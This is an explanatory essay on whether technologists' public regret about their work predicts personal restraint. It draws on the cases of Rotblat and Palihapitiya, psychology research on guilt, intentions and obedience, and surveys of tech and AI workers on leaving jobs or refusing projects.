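# Does Expressed Remorse Among Technologists Predict Actual Restraint?

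## What counts as remorse, and what counts as restraint?

People who build powerful technologies sometimes say publicly that they regret the work or fear where it is heading. Physicists did so after the atomic bomb, and some biologists, social media executives and artificial intelligence (AI) researchers have done so since. Listeners tend to expect that the speaker will then stop or the field will slow down. Joseph Rotblat, a Polish-born physicist, left the Anglo-American atomic bomb project on Christmas Eve 1944, after Germany had given up its own. He says in *Rotblat Account* that an intelligence chief insisted he tell nobody why. Chamath Palihapitiya, once Facebook's head of user growth, told a Stanford audience in November 2017 that he felt "tremendous guilt" (Meyer, 2017, *Facebook Is 'Ripping Apart' Society, Former Executive Warns*), but he had left the company in 2011.

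Rotblat stopped his work without publicly expressing regret, and Palihapitiya expressed regret after he had already left Facebook. Whether remorse and restraint usually go together is an empirical question, and the answer depends a good deal on how each is defined.

### Remorse and its neighbours

Expressed remorse is a builder's public statement that their own past work was wrong or harmful, or that they wish they had not done it. Wojtowicz's *The Purity of Agent-Regret* starts from a famous example from the philosopher Bernard Williams, in which a lorry driver who is driving carefully hits and kills a child. Any bystander can regret the death, but only the driver can regret having killed the child, which Williams called agent-regret. Guilt also concerns one's own act, but it involves fault, as it would if the driver had been drunk. Expressed remorse covers both the engineer who admits to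 carelessness and the one who thinks nobody could have known about the harm but still wishes they had not built the thing.

Wojtowicz argues that people can regret an act without regretting its result, or the reverse, whereas the usual account is that they regret the act because they regret the result. One example is a rifleman in a firing squad who believes the convict deserved to die but wishes that he himself had not fired. Technologists who express regret could likewise act quite differently depending on what they regret. A physicist who thinks her country needs the weapon, but cannot bear to have made it, has a reason to quit and no obvious reason to campaign. An engineer who sees nothing wrong in his own part but hates what the product has done has a reason to campaign, though perhaps none to quit.

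Much of what newspapers call inventors' remorse is regret about how others used the work. *From nuclear fallout to emoji callouts* (Shaked), a popular list of regretful inventors, includes Kamran Loghman, who developed pepper spray for the FBI in the 1980s and later regretted its use against nonviolent demonstrators. Someone can regret that use and still think the invention was sound. *Feeling Responsible* (Ferguson, 2024) draws on an existing distinction between the agent, who regrets their own actions, and the evaluator, who regrets a state of affairs that somebody else brought about. It adds a position between them, "social-regret", for people with a tie to whoever did the harm, such as a schoolgirl who learns that her grandfather worked on the bomb. An employee who never worked on their company's harmful product may be in a similar position, uncomfortable because of their connection to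 the company but with no action of their own to take back.

Yonatan Dubi, a chemist whom Shaked interviewed, calls regret about a technology a "romantic notion", since one can regret only how people use it. If he is right, builders who regret the technology itself are mistaken. But Dubi also says that J. Robert Oppenheimer, the bomb project's scientific director, knew beforehand that the bomb would be used. If a maker knows in advance how a technology will be used, it is hard to see why only its users should have cause for regret.

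Anticipatory unease is moral worry that a builder voices before the harm occurs, while the work can still stop or change. It can exist without remorse. Sam Altman, chief executive of OpenAI, spoke of losing sleep and signed a public warning about extinction from AI, yet by Shaked's account he also said that he had no regrets about developing ChatGPT. Unvoiced doubts do not meet this definition. Daily Herald's *Ex-Facebook VP* quotes Palihapitiya as recalling that in the "deep, deep recesses of our minds, we kind of knew something bad could happen". Colleagues cannot respond to a doubt that nobody voices, and a doubt first reported years later is hard to distinguish from hindsight.

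Corporate apologies should also be treated separately from individual remorse. Facebook responded to Palihapitiya by saying that it took responsibility for how its platform is used and that it "was a very different company" when he worked there, according to Business Insider's *Facebook responds to former exec who feels 'tremendous guilt'*. Such a statement commits no particular builder to anything, so it should be checked against the company's later conduct. Individuals can also retract their remorse, so a count of remorseful technologists depends partly on when it is made. Palihapitiya soon wrote that he believed Facebook to be "a force for good in the world", according to Business Insider's *Former Facebook exec*.

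### Timing and power over the work

Unease and remorse differ largely in timing, which affects what a person can still do. *Social Control of Technological Risks* restates a dilemma that David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, posed for whole societies. Early in a technology's life, people know too little about its effects to choose the right controls. By the time they know enough, groups with an interest in the technology have grown up around it and obstruct control. Individual builders face a small version of the same problem. An engineer who worries in the first year has little evidence of harm, but much of her work is still ahead of her. Ten years later, the evidence may be plain, but the product may already be finished.

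Someone still building a technology can refuse further work on it. Someone who has left can campaign, give money or help repair the damage, but no longer has a job to resign from, so it would be a mistake to classify a retired engineer as having "failed to stop".

Even people in the job differ in how much they control. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (Abdalla, Abdalla and colleagues, 2026), a survey of computer science students' job searches, cites earlier research in which software engineers had ethical concerns but often lacked the power to address them. They worried mostly about how others would use the technology, but they could influence only its design. *That's important, but* (2023), a study of how computer science researchers foresee harm, cites a book by Rob Kling on how employers' power over programmers can keep ethical problems out of discussion. It also cites interviews with volunteers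 who wrote open-source deepfake software, which puts one person's face on another's body in a video. They felt unable to control how others used the code, because anyone may take open-source code. Such a volunteer can stop working on the software at any time but has almost no control over what he has already released.

### The outcomes

A builder's conduct after voicing remorse or unease falls under one or more of these headings. Personal restraint means the builder stops, refuses, leaves or redirects their own work at some personal sacrifice.

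| Outcome | What it covers | Is it personal restraint? |
|---|---|---|
| No visible change | The builder carries on with the same work, or has already left and does nothing further that outsiders can see | No |
| Objection inside the organization | Complaints to managers, internal petitions, attempts to alter or delay a project | No, unless the builder also holds back work |
| Advocacy | Public or political work for rules on the technology, from inside or outside the industry | No |
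| Changed research | A move to a different problem, method or field | Yes, if it costs the builder something |
| Refusal or resignation | Declining a task, a grant or a job, or leaving one | Yes, if it costs the builder something |
| Collective restraint | A company, field or government halts, delays or limits a line of work | No; it describes the technology's course |

The condition that restraint involve a personal sacrifice is meant to exclude the engineer who leaves for a better salary and only afterwards gives a moral reason. It is hard to apply because outsiders can rarely judge how much a lost promotion or a broken friendship matters to someone, and a wealthy founder may give up a fortune with little effect on their life.

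One person can show several outcomes. Rotblat resigned, moved his research to the medical uses of nuclear physics, and then spent decades on advocacy, including the Pugwash Conferences, where scientists from many countries discussed the nuclear danger. A tally that allowed only one outcome per person would lose most of this. It could also lead readers to mistake advocacy for stopping. Someone may lobby for strict rules while still building the technology, and the record should include both facts.

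Collective restraint concerns what happened to the technology, which may not follow from what any individual did. The bomb project continued after Rotblat left. The effect of one person's refusal depends largely on replaceability, the degree to which someone else would do the same work. A government can also ban research whose practitioners regret nothing. A moratorium, an agreed and usually temporary halt to a defined kind of work, is one form of collective restraint, and it may need only a few uneasy people in influential positions.

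### Exit, voice and loyalty

The economist Albert Hirschman's *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970) supplied the standard vocabulary for an individual's choices when a firm, an organization or a state gets worse. Exit means leaving, as customers do when they switch brands, and voice means objecting in order to change the organization. Loyalty is an attachment to the organization that makes people slower to leave and so gives voice more time to work. In the table above, resignation is exit and internal objection is voice, while a change of research within the same laboratory is something like a partial exit.

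Hirschman also claims that the two responses affect each other. Managers listen harder to a complaint when the person complaining could leave. But when leaving is easy, the people who care most about quality, and who would have complained most effectively, tend to leave first. If technologists behave the same way, a team's most troubled engineer shows clear personal restraint by resigning, but also makes the rest of the team less likely to object.

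He also saw that some forms of exit are incomplete. Parents who move a child from a public to a private school still live in a town that depends on the public school, and a weapons designer who quits still lives in a world with the weapon. People who leave therefore have a reason to keep using voice from outside, which may be why the same people so often both leave and advocate.

The framework is an imperfect fit for technologists who are uneasy about what they build. Hirschman wrote about organizations in decline, but a laboratory that troubles its staff may be succeeding at what it set out to do. Silence is also ambiguous in his terms, because someone who stays and says nothing could be loyal, afraid or untroubled.

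### What "predict" requires

Testing whether remorse predicts restraint requires comparing two probabilities. P(restraint | remorse) is the probability that a builder shows restraint, given that they voiced remorse, and P(restraint | no remorse) is the same probability for builders who did not. Remorse carries information about restraint only if the two differ, so a high P(restraint | remorse) is not enough on its own to show that it does.

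In a hypothetical group of 1,000 people who build some technology, 100 express remorse and 900 stay silent. Twenty of the 100 stop the work, as do 90 of the 900.

| Invented figures | Stopped | Carried on | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voiced remorse | 20 | 80 | 100 |
| Stayed silent | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| All builders | 110 | 890 | 1,000 |

People who expressed remorse were twice as likely to stop as those who did not (20% versus 10%). The base rate, or the share of the whole group who stopped, was 11%. Yet 80% of the remorseful carried on, and 90 of the 110 people who stopped had expressed no remorse. Remorse can therefore predict restraint and still be a poor guide to what a given speaker will do or where restraint comes from.

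Psychologists who study causal judgement use the same arithmetic. *Illusions of causality* (Matute, Blanco and colleagues, 2015) describes an index called Δp, the probability of an outcome when a possible cause is present minus its probability when the cause is absent. If the four inner cells of the table are a, b, c and d, reading across the rows, then Δp = a/(a+b) − c/(c+d). Here that is 0.20 − 0.10, or 0.10. If 180 of the silent builders had stopped, Δp would be zero and remorse would not predict restraint, even though the same 20 people would still have spoken and stopped.

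People often fail to notice when two things are unrelated. In the experiments that Matute and colleagues review, participants typically see the records of invented patients, some of whom take a drug and some of whom recover. Even when recovery is equally common with and without the drug, participants often judge that the drug works. The illusion is stronger when recovery is common or when many patients take the drug, because in either case more patients happen to take the drug and recover. Anyone who learns about technologists from profiles of the repentant sees few who expressed no remorse, and so has little to compare the repentant with.

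A positive Δp would still not show that remorse causes restraint. Savings, seniority or a second job offer might make it easier for a person both to express remorse and to stop. Expressed remorse could then still help predict restraint, but encouraging people to confess might not produce more of it.

### Why the table is hard to fill in

Nobody has a complete record of what every builder of a technology felt, said and did. The public learns of only some cases, and if those are not typical of the rest, the resulting distortion is called selection bias. Shaked's list, which runs from Mikhail Kalashnikov, who designed the AK-47 rifle, to the breeder of the first labradoodle, includes only people who expressed regret, so it has no cases for the bottom row. Selective reporting can also distort the top row. Suppose, in the invented population, that reporters cover half of the 20 people who spoke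 and stopped but only a tenth of the 80 who spoke and carried on. Readers would then learn of ten who stopped and eight who did not, and would put the chance of restraint after remorse at 56% instead of 20%. The bias could also run the other way if reporters prefer stories about hypocrisy.

People who refuse quietly are even harder to count. A scientist who declines a project or lets a contract lapse usually leaves no public record of the reason. Rotblat's official reason for leaving the bomb project was worry about his wife in Poland. In *Retrospective*, an obituary in *Science*, Holdren called him the only scientist to leave the project on moral grounds, but that count includes only people whose reasons became known. If Rotblat had kept to the cover story, it would have been zero. Missing such cases makes remorse look like a better predictor than it is. If a researcher finds only 45 of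 the 90 silent builders who stopped, and records the others as still at work, the silent group's rate falls to 5% and remorse appears to quadruple the chance of restraint.

Silence is also weak evidence that someone has no misgivings. Among the final-year students and recent graduates whom Abdalla and colleagues surveyed, 30% were concerned about military use of their labour, but respondents guessed that only 17% of their field felt that way. In any real data, the people who said nothing will include many who were uneasy, so comparing them with people who spoke up tests the effect of speaking up, and only loosely the effect of feeling bad.

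The last difficulty is that people often speak only after they have left, when an employer has less hold over them, so the statement follows the act it is supposed to predict. If 15 of the 20 invented builders who both spoke and stopped spoke only afterwards, then 85 people voiced remorse while still at work, and 5 of them (6%) went on to stop. Of the 915 who were silent at the time, 105 (11%) stopped. Counted this way, the builders who voiced remorse were about half as likely to stop as those who had not.

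## Do guilt and regret change what people do?

Psychologists have studied whether moral feelings lead to action mostly in students, patients, jail inmates and office workers, so their evidence bears only indirectly on technologists. But it covers people whom profiles of repentant inventors leave out, including those who felt little remorse and those who meant to act but didn't. On the whole, guilt and good intentions are associated with better behaviour, but people do much less than they predict they will.

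### Guilt about an act, shame about the self

Psychologists distinguish guilt, the thought that "I did something bad" (*Shame Withdraws, Guilt Corrects*), from shame, the thought that one is a bad person. *Feeling One Thing and Doing Another* gives the usual reason for expecting guilt to change behavior more than shame does. A single act is specific and under one's control, so a guilty person can act differently next time, while a flaw in one's whole character looks much harder to fix.

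In *Two Faces of Shame*, Tangney, Stuewig and Martinez (2014) tested whether proneness to guilt or shame predicted reoffending among jail inmates. They assessed 476 inmates shortly after incarceration, interviewed 332 of them a year after release, and obtained arrest records for 446. Inmates who were more prone to guilt reoffended less in that first year. Proneness to shame made no clear difference overall, apparently because it had opposing effects. Shame-prone inmates tended to blame other people, and those who did so reoffended more. When shame did not lead to blame, it was associated with less reoffending.

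This offers some hope that remorse leads to restraint, but the researchers measured a disposition to feel guilt and did not test whether an inmate who said sorry for a particular crime was less likely to commit another. The Association for Psychological Science's *After Committing a Crime, Guilt and Shame Predict Re-Offense*, a press release about the study, blurs this distinction by referring to the guilt that inmates "express". The researchers also could not assign guilt at random, so guilt-prone inmates may have differed from the rest in other ways that kept them out of jail.

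Some scholars also doubt that guilt is the good emotion and shame the bad one. *Intersubjectivity and interaction as crucial for understanding the moral role of shame* points out that Tangney and Stuewig themselves think some shame is better for offenders than no self-critical emotion at all. If shame is linked to moral sense in offenders, it is unclear why it would not be in everyone else.

How specifically a person describes the wrong may also matter. *Integrating Guilt and Shame into the Self-Concept* cites experiments by Conway and Peetz in which people recalled their own immoral acts. Those who thought about the act in specific terms tended to make up for it afterwards, while those who thought about it abstractly tended to keep behaving the same way. If this holds for public statements, an engineer who regrets shipping a named feature is more likely to change course than one who regrets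 "what the industry has become".

### From intending to doing

Guilt often leads people to resolve to behave differently, and psychologists have studied whether resolutions change behaviour much more thoroughly than whether guilt does. Webb and Sheeran (2006), in *Does changing behavioral intentions engender behavior change?*, pooled 47 experiments that randomly assigned people to a treatment that strengthened their intentions or to a comparison group. The treatments raised intentions by d = 0.66 and changed behaviour by d = 0.36, where d is the difference between the two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation. If both measures follow a bell curve, the average treated person had stronger intentions than about 75% of the comparison group, but changed their behaviour more than only about 64% of that group.

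Even the 0.36 probably overstates the effect of intentions a little. Conner and Norman (2025), in *Attitudes, intentions and behavior change*, note that the same meta-analysis included 15 other studies in which treatments barely changed intentions (d = 0.07). Behaviour in those studies still changed by 0.20, so treatments must also affect behaviour in other ways, perhaps by making people more confident. Results vary in later reviews. Across 11 experiments on physical activity, a 0.45 change in intentions came with only a 0.15 change in behaviour, while across 25 experiments on exercise and diet, a 0.64 change in intentions came with a 0.41 change in behaviour.

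Most of the gap between intention and behaviour comes from people who intend to act but don't. Sheeran and Webb (2016), in *The Intention–Behavior Gap*, call them "inclined abstainers". Far fewer people act without having intended to. Some abstainers forget or miss their chance, but that is unlikely to explain why a physicist stays in a weapons laboratory for ten years. Others have a competing goal. In six of nine tests that Conner and Norman cite, intentions to exercise predicted behaviour less well when they conflicted with something else the person wanted.

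Stable intentions predict behaviour much better than unstable ones. In one study, the correlation between intention and behaviour was 0.60 among people whose intentions held steady and 0.27 among those whose intentions wavered. Anticipated regret, the expectation that one will later regret failing to act, also helps predict behaviour. Someone who thinks "I will hate myself if I am still here when this launches" has a reason to act that a person sorry about last year's launch may lack.

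These studies mostly concern health behaviours such as exercise, diet and medical screening. Quitting a career is a far greater sacrifice than going to the gym, and people carry out difficult intentions less often than easy ones. Personal restraint also usually means doing less of something, and there is some evidence that stopping is harder than starting. Conner and Norman describe a meta-analysis of 87 interventions that changed attitudes, in which those meant to increase a behaviour had larger effects than those meant to reduce one.

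### Predicted and actual disobedience

Health studies rarely test whether people will defy someone in charge for reasons of conscience. Bocchiaro, Zimbardo and Van Lange (2012) tested this in *To Defy or Not to Defy*, an experiment with 149 students at VU University in Amsterdam.

The experimenter first asked each student to name a few fellow students. He then described an earlier study in which he had cut people off from sight and sound. The participants had panicked and hallucinated, and he had refused to let them stop. He said he wanted to repeat the study at the university and asked the student to write an enthusiastic message urging the named students to take part. He mentioned that the university's research committee was collecting opinions on the study and that forms were available in the next room. He left the student alone for three minutes to think, then led the student to that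 room, which held a computer, the forms and a mailbox. The message had to include words such as "exciting" and "superb" and leave out the dangers. He left again for seven minutes, during which the student could write the message, refuse, or post a complaint to the committee.

About 77% wrote the message, 14% refused without complaining, and 9% reported the experimenter. The researchers also described the situation to other students and asked what they would do. According to Storyboard That, a study-aid website, 3.6% of these students expected to obey and nearly two-thirds expected to report the experimenter. They guessed that only 18.8% of typical students would comply.

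In *On the dynamics of disobedience*, Bocchiaro and Zimbardo (2017) repeated the procedure with 600 students at the University of Palermo, 100 in each of six conditions. They made small changes and left out the complaint form.

| Response to the unethical request | Predicted, Amsterdam | Actual, Amsterdam | Predicted, Palermo | Actual, Palermo |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obey | 3.6% | 77% | 14% | 79% |
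| Refuse | 31.9% | 14% | 86% | 21% |
| Report | 64.5% | 9% | no option | no option |

The table compares predictions from one group with the behaviour of another, so it cannot show whether any individual acted against their own prediction. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo also acknowledge that asking "What would you do?" may hint that something is wrong, and that some students may have seen writing the message as a favour to a likeable researcher. Still, these explanations cannot easily account for a gap of 65 percentage points in Palermo and an even larger one in Amsterdam.

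The other conditions in Palermo changed the situation but not the request. When two confederates posing as participants objected and refused in the same room, 76% of students refused. Among students who only heard that earlier students had refused, 26% refused, which was not reliably different from the 21% who refused unprompted. When the experimenter added a demand that students attend a series of long meetings, 59% refused.

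Some of these refusals had little to do with conscience. One student called the research "useful and valuable" but did not want to go to the meetings, and two said they would have written the message if the others had not objected. An outside observer would have counted all three refusals as restraint. Some technologists who stop may also be following their colleagues or avoiding a nuisance.

### How a confession could reduce action

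So far remorse has looked weak at worst. It could also backfire, if confessing takes the place of doing something.

Moral licensing is the idea that people who have done or said something good feel permitted to do something worse afterwards. An executive who has publicly admitted fault might feel that he has made amends and go back to the same work. Sachdeva, Iliev and Medin (2009), in *Sinning Saints and Saintly Sinners*, asked 46 students to write a story about themselves using flattering words such as "generous", unflattering words such as "greedy", or neutral words. They then invited the students to give up to $10 to charity. Students who wrote flattering stories gave an average of $1.07, compared with $2.71 for neutral stories and $5.30 for unflattering ones.

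The result has not held up well. In *Three Attempts to Replicate the Moral Licensing Effect*, Blanken, van de Ven and colleagues (2014) ran versions of these experiments with 105, 150 and 940 people and found no licensing in any of them. Three of the same researchers did find an average effect of d = 0.31 in a 2015 meta-analysis of 91 licensing studies, but journals tend to publish positive results, which can inflate the average. When Kuper and Bott (2019) corrected for this in *Has the Evidence for Moral Licensing Been Inflated by Publication Bias?*, one method cut the effect to 0.18 and another to about zero.

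Licensing theory also makes no clear prediction about remorse. A public confession is a creditable act, which should license worse behaviour, but it is also an unflattering story about oneself, and in the original experiment people who told such stories gave the most. Harris, Benson and Hall (1975) tested confession more directly in *The Effects of Confession on Altruism*, asking Catholics for charitable donations outside a church. People on their way in to confession gave more readily than people on their way out. This fits the idea that confessing relieves guilt that would otherwise prompt good works, but the field study is old and small, and receiving absolution from a priest is very different from expressing remorse in a conference talk.

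The psychologist Albert Bandura described another route, which he called moral disengagement. People normally hold back from acts they would condemn in themselves. But they can keep their standards and still avoid condemning themselves by redescribing the act, their part in it or its victims. He listed eight mechanisms, set out here with invented examples.

| Mechanism | What an engineer might say |
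|---|---|
| Moral justification | "This keeps the country safe." |
| Euphemistic labelling | "We optimise engagement." |
| Advantageous comparison | "Our rivals are far worse." |
| Displacement of responsibility | "Management decides what ships." |
| Diffusion of responsibility | "Hundreds of us worked on it." |
| Minimising the consequences | "Nobody has shown real harm." |
| Dehumanisation | "They're only data points." |
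| Blaming the victims | "Users agreed to the terms." |

Several of these excuses can be part of an expression of regret. Someone who says "We all got this wrong" admits a wrong but spreads the responsibility so thinly that nobody in particular has to do anything. Osofsky, Bandura and Zimbardo (2005) looked for such reasoning among American prison staff in *The Role of Moral Disengagement in the Execution Process*. Members of execution teams disengaged the most, and staff who comforted the condemned and the families disengaged the least. The study cannot establish whether the excuses made the job possible or resulted from it. This matters less than it seems for predicting restraint, since either way a troubled person can stay in the work and feel less troubled.

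### How a confession could bind the speaker

There is a decent case for the opposite view, that people find it harder to go back on something they have said in public. In one of the Palermo conditions, a professor first asked students to give false testimony against a colleague, and nearly all of them refused. When the experimenter then made his own request, 42% refused him too, twice the usual rate. Bocchiaro and Zimbardo excluded five students who had agreed to the professor's request, but counting all five as obeying the experimenter would lower the figure only to 40%. They attribute the rise to a wish to be consistent, though they also suggest that the earlier request may have put students in a critical frame of mind. These students had also actually refused a request, which goes further than expressing regret.

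Stone, Aronson and colleagues (1994) tested something closer to public remorse in *Inducing Hypocrisy as a Means of Encouraging Young Adults to Use Condoms*. Some students recorded a speech urging others to use condoms, then recalled times they had failed to use them. When later given the chance to buy condoms cheaply, 83% did. Half or fewer did in the groups that only gave the speech, only recalled their failures, or did neither. Stating a standard and admitting to having broken it seems uncomfortable enough to prompt action, at least when the action is inexpensive and can be taken immediately.

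An audience can have the opposite effect when people state an intention about who they want to be. Sheeran and Webb cite work by Gollwitzer and colleagues in which people were less likely to carry out such intentions if others had noticed them, apparently because being recognised as that kind of person satisfied them. A technologist whom journalists already call the conscience of the industry might feel less need to live up to that description.

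Sacrifice may help distinguish sincere remorse from insincere remorse. Anyone can make an apology that requires no sacrifice, but a person who isn't sorry has little reason to give something up. *Do Sincere Apologies Need to Be Costly?* (Ohtsubo and Watanabe, 2009) found that people judged apologies more sincere when they involved a sacrifice. *Toward an Understanding of the Economics of Apologies* (Halperin, Ho and colleagues, 2022) tested apologies on 1.5 million Uber customers whose rides had run late. Apologies worked best with a coupon, and repeated apologies could do more harm than not apologizing.

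Both studies measured how the injured party responds, so they give no direct evidence that people who make a sacrifice to apologise behave better afterwards. The argument that they would is that insincere people are unlikely to make the sacrifice, and that making it can limit what a person is able to do later. A researcher who gives up unvested shares and publicly accuses her employer has made it hard to return, whatever she feels a year later. If this is right, what a technologist gave up by confessing is a better guide to their later behaviour than how moving the confession was, which is of very little use.

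### Professionals in organizations

The nearest evidence on skilled employees comes from whistleblowing, which means reporting an employer's wrongdoing to someone who can act on it. *Whistleblowing in Organizations* (Mesmer-Magnus and Viswesvaran, 2005) combined 193 correlations from 26 samples totaling 18,781 people. Characteristics of the person, the setting and the wrongdoing correlated more strongly with the intention to blow the whistle than with actually doing it. So a theory that explains what employees say they would do well is likely to explain what they actually do less well. The comparison is rough because it draws on different studies with different methods.

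Oelrich (2021), in *Intention without action*, asked both questions in a single survey of 1,416 private-sector employees in China, Germany and Russia. Those who had suspected serious fraud or corruption at work said whether they had reported it, and the rest said how likely they would be to report it. On a scale from 1 to 5, actual reporting averaged 2.70 among 233 people and hypothetical reporting averaged 3.35 among 935. Oelrich scored an actual "no" as 1 and an actual "yes" as 5, so about 42% of those who faced the decision reported. The gap was much smaller than among the students, and the rate of action was much higher.

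Fear of retaliation had a larger effect on real decisions than on imagined ones. In Oelrich's linear model, each extra point of fear lowered real reporting by 0.32 points and hypothetical reporting by only 0.08. Employees apparently underestimate how much fear will affect their decision to report. Some of the difference could also come from hindsight, if people who kept quiet later remember being more afraid than they were. Rank, length of service and gender made no significant difference, so the study offers little evidence that senior people find it easier to speak up.

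Fraud is an easier case than most technologists face, because it is already illegal and there is a compliance officer to report it to. An engineer with anticipatory unease usually objects to lawful work that has yet to cause harm and that respected colleagues may think is fine. According to The Psychologist, a 2012 study by Miceli and colleagues suggests that whether employees report is influenced by having enough evidence, how co-workers react and whether they feel they have leverage. The uneasy engineer may lack evidence, support from co-workers and leverage. Surveys of engineers give more direct evidence of how many act anyway.

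Skilled professionals have some advantages over a student in a laboratory. Many can find another job, and they have months or years to decide rather than minutes. They can use that time to save money and find allies, but they can also get used to the work.

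## How many uneasy technologists act on their unease?

Technology workers who see a decision they think could do harm usually tell somebody about it. A minority leave their jobs, a little under one in five by the best estimate, which comes from a 2019 British survey. But that figure covers people who worried about a decision at work, many of whom may have had no part in it and nothing to regret. The main surveys did not measure both remorse and later action in the same people, so anyone who wants to know how many remorseful technologists act has to infer it from related rates.

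### Who complained and who left

The polling company Ipsos MORI surveyed 1,010 UK tech workers online in early 2019 for Doteveryone, a think tank that promoted responsible technology. Miller and Coldicutt (2019), in *People, Power and Technology*, report that 287 of the workers (28%) had been in a situation at work where someone made a decision about a technology that they felt could have negative consequences for people or society. Of those 287, 51% raised it with colleagues, 47% told a manager or human resources, 29% reported it to an outside body, 18% left the company and 10% did nothing.

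The percentages add up to more than 100 because people could choose several answers, so the exact share who only talked to colleagues is unknown. It is at most 43%, since 90% did something and 47% went to a manager or HR.

Fifty-three people left, which is 18% of the 287 who had seen a harmful decision but only 5% of all 1,010 workers. The same calculation applies to the other groups that Miller and Coldicutt single out.

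| Group | Saw a potentially harmful decision | Of those, left | Of the whole group, left |
|---|---|---|---|
| All tech workers | 28% | 18% | 5% |
| Workers in AI | 59% | 27% | 16% |
| Senior managers | 47% | 26% | 12% |

AI workers were about three times as likely as tech workers in general to have left a job over a decision that worried them. More of the difference comes from seeing such decisions than from leaving over them. AI workers were about twice as likely to have seen one, and about one and a half times as likely to leave once they had.

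If the 287 were a random sample, the true share who left could plausibly be anywhere from 14% to 23%. The figure for AI is less certain, because the AI workers who left can only be some of the same 53 people. The question had no time limit, so the 5% covers whole careers up to 2019 and is not an annual rate.

The sample excluded people who had left the industry altogether, which would make the 18% too low. Memory probably makes it too high, because people who resigned over a decision will remember it, while some who stayed may have come to think it was harmless and answered that they had never seen a harmful one. If another 101 people (10% of the sample) had seen a harmful decision, stayed and forgotten it, the share who left would fall to 14%.

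Staying is also not always a failure to act. Among those who reported a concern inside or outside the company, 79% said it was resolved satisfactorily, rising to 93% in AI. The AI figure is a bit odd given that 27% left. If only 7% of those who reported were dissatisfied, most of the leavers must have quit without reporting, quit despite a satisfactory answer, or had more than one such concern.

It is also unclear how much the leavers gave up, because the survey did not measure it. Miller and Coldicutt cite a finding that 93% of UK employers had struggled to fill tech jobs in the past year, so many leavers could presumably find another job quickly. The 18% is therefore better read as a rate of exit than as a rate of personal restraint.

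### Regret and compliance in Silicon Valley

*A New Digital Divide?* (Miklian and Hoelscher, 2025) came closer to measuring remorse. The researchers surveyed 421 software developers in Silicon Valley and the wider Bay Area by smartphone in mid-2024. Over half said they had regretted the social impact of a project they had worked on at their current company. In the next question, the researchers asked what the developers would do if they felt pressure in their work to restrict people's freedoms, for example by creating a security feature that could be used to surveil citizens. Some 74% said they would still build it, and 26% said they would refuse or escalate the issue.

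The survey does not establish that regretful developers mostly do as they are told, although a reader could easily conclude this from the trade news site IT Brew (2026), which reported the two results one after the other. The second question was about an imagined request, and Miklian and Hoelscher do not say how the people who felt regret answered it. The totals are compatible with very different relationships between regret and refusal. If exactly half the sample felt regret, the possibilities are as follows.

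| How the two answers are related | Regretful developers who would refuse or escalate | Other developers who would |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone who would refuse feels regret | 52% | 0% |
| No relationship | 26% | 26% |
| Nobody who would refuse feels regret | 0% | 52% |

The 52% ceiling is 26 divided by 50. Because more than half of the developers felt regret, the true ceiling is lower, and would be 43% if 60% of them felt it. So at least about half of the regretful developers, and possibly all of them, said they would build the feature. These figures don't show whether regret makes refusal more likely, less likely or neither.

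Cross-tabulating the two answers would settle the question for this sample in a few minutes. Miklian and Hoelscher offer open access to the full dataset, but their paper doesn't link to it, and the questionnaire is available only on request. They have since published the paper in *Information, Communication and Society*.

Even that cross-tabulation would not show how many regretful developers resign. The regret question covers only the developer's current company, so a developer who quit over a regretted project could truthfully answer no about their new employer. The 26% also combines refusal, which could be personal restraint, with escalation, which is an objection inside the organization.

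### What people say they would do

Machine learning researchers sound much more willing to act. For *Ethics and Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Zhang, Anderljung and colleagues (2021) emailed 3,030 researchers who had papers accepted at two leading conferences, and 524 (17%) completed at least part of the survey. Among those who opposed other researchers' work on lethal autonomous weapons, 75% said they would avoid such a project if their own organization took it on, 42% said they would resign or threaten to resign, and less than 1% said they would do nothing.

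Of all the researchers, 31% said they would resign or threaten to, and 25% said they would speak out in the media or online. The 31% made up 42% of those who opposed such work, which implies that about 74% of the sample opposed it (0.31 ÷ 0.42). Zhang and colleagues ran the survey in autumn 2019, the year after Google employees protested against Project Maven, a Pentagon contract, so respondents had a real case to think of.

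These answers are hard to compare with what British AI workers said they had done. Of the workers with a concern, 27% had left, while 42% of the researchers said they would resign or threaten to. The direction of the difference fits the laboratory evidence that people overestimate their own defiance. But a weapon that kills without human control is graver than most of what troubled the British workers, who mentioned addictive features and poor testing, and threatening to resign is much easier than resigning. The researchers who responded were also more likely than those who did not to work in universities, where few expect their employer to start building weapons, so a promise to resign may have seemed safe.

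The wording of a survey question can matter as much as the sample. Stack Overflow (2018), a question-and-answer site for programmers, surveyed over 100,000 developers and found that only "tiny fractions" would write unethical code. The trade publication Computer Weekly put the share who would consider it in certain circumstances at around 40%. Yet 74% of those surveyed in Silicon Valley would build a security feature that restricts freedoms. The samples differ, but so do the questions. Developers asked about "unethical" code have already been told it is wrong, while those asked about a security feature must judge for themselves and can decide that security is a good thing.

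Abdalla and colleagues avoided part of this problem by comparing computer science students' concerns with the jobs they had applied for. About 65% had applied to at least one of Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, Meta and Microsoft. When a student was worried about, say, military use of their labour and had applied to a company with military contracts, the survey gave examples of that company's conduct. Depending on the issue, between 50% and 83% of these students were already at least somewhat aware of the examples. Only 55% of the concerned students who had applied to such companies said they were now less likely to apply.

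The applications are real behaviour, but the 55% is again an intention, which students stated just after being shown the contradiction in a questionnaire. The figure probably overstates how many will change their plans. Students asked to rank six considerations in a job put pay first and ethical concerns last.

### Speaking up and being punished for it

Technologists report wrongdoing more often than surveys about fear suggest. In a poll of 280 UK software engineers by Engprax (2023), a Scottish software auditing firm, 53% had suspected wrongdoing at work. Of those who reported it, 75% said they faced retaliation the last time they did so. Among those who stayed silent, 59% cited possible retaliation from management and 44% from colleagues.

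Computer Weekly's *Software engineers worry about speaking out* adds that 116 engineers reported wrongdoing. About 148 engineers (53% of 280) had suspected it, so roughly 78% of those who suspected wrongdoing reported it. About 32 kept quiet, so the finding that 59% of them feared management rests on about 19 people. The reporting rate is one of the highest in these surveys, although the poll was publicized as evidence of a climate of fear.

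The 78% figure is hard to apply to moral unease about lawful products, because wrongdoing in this poll included fraud, bribery, negligence and breaches of legal obligations.

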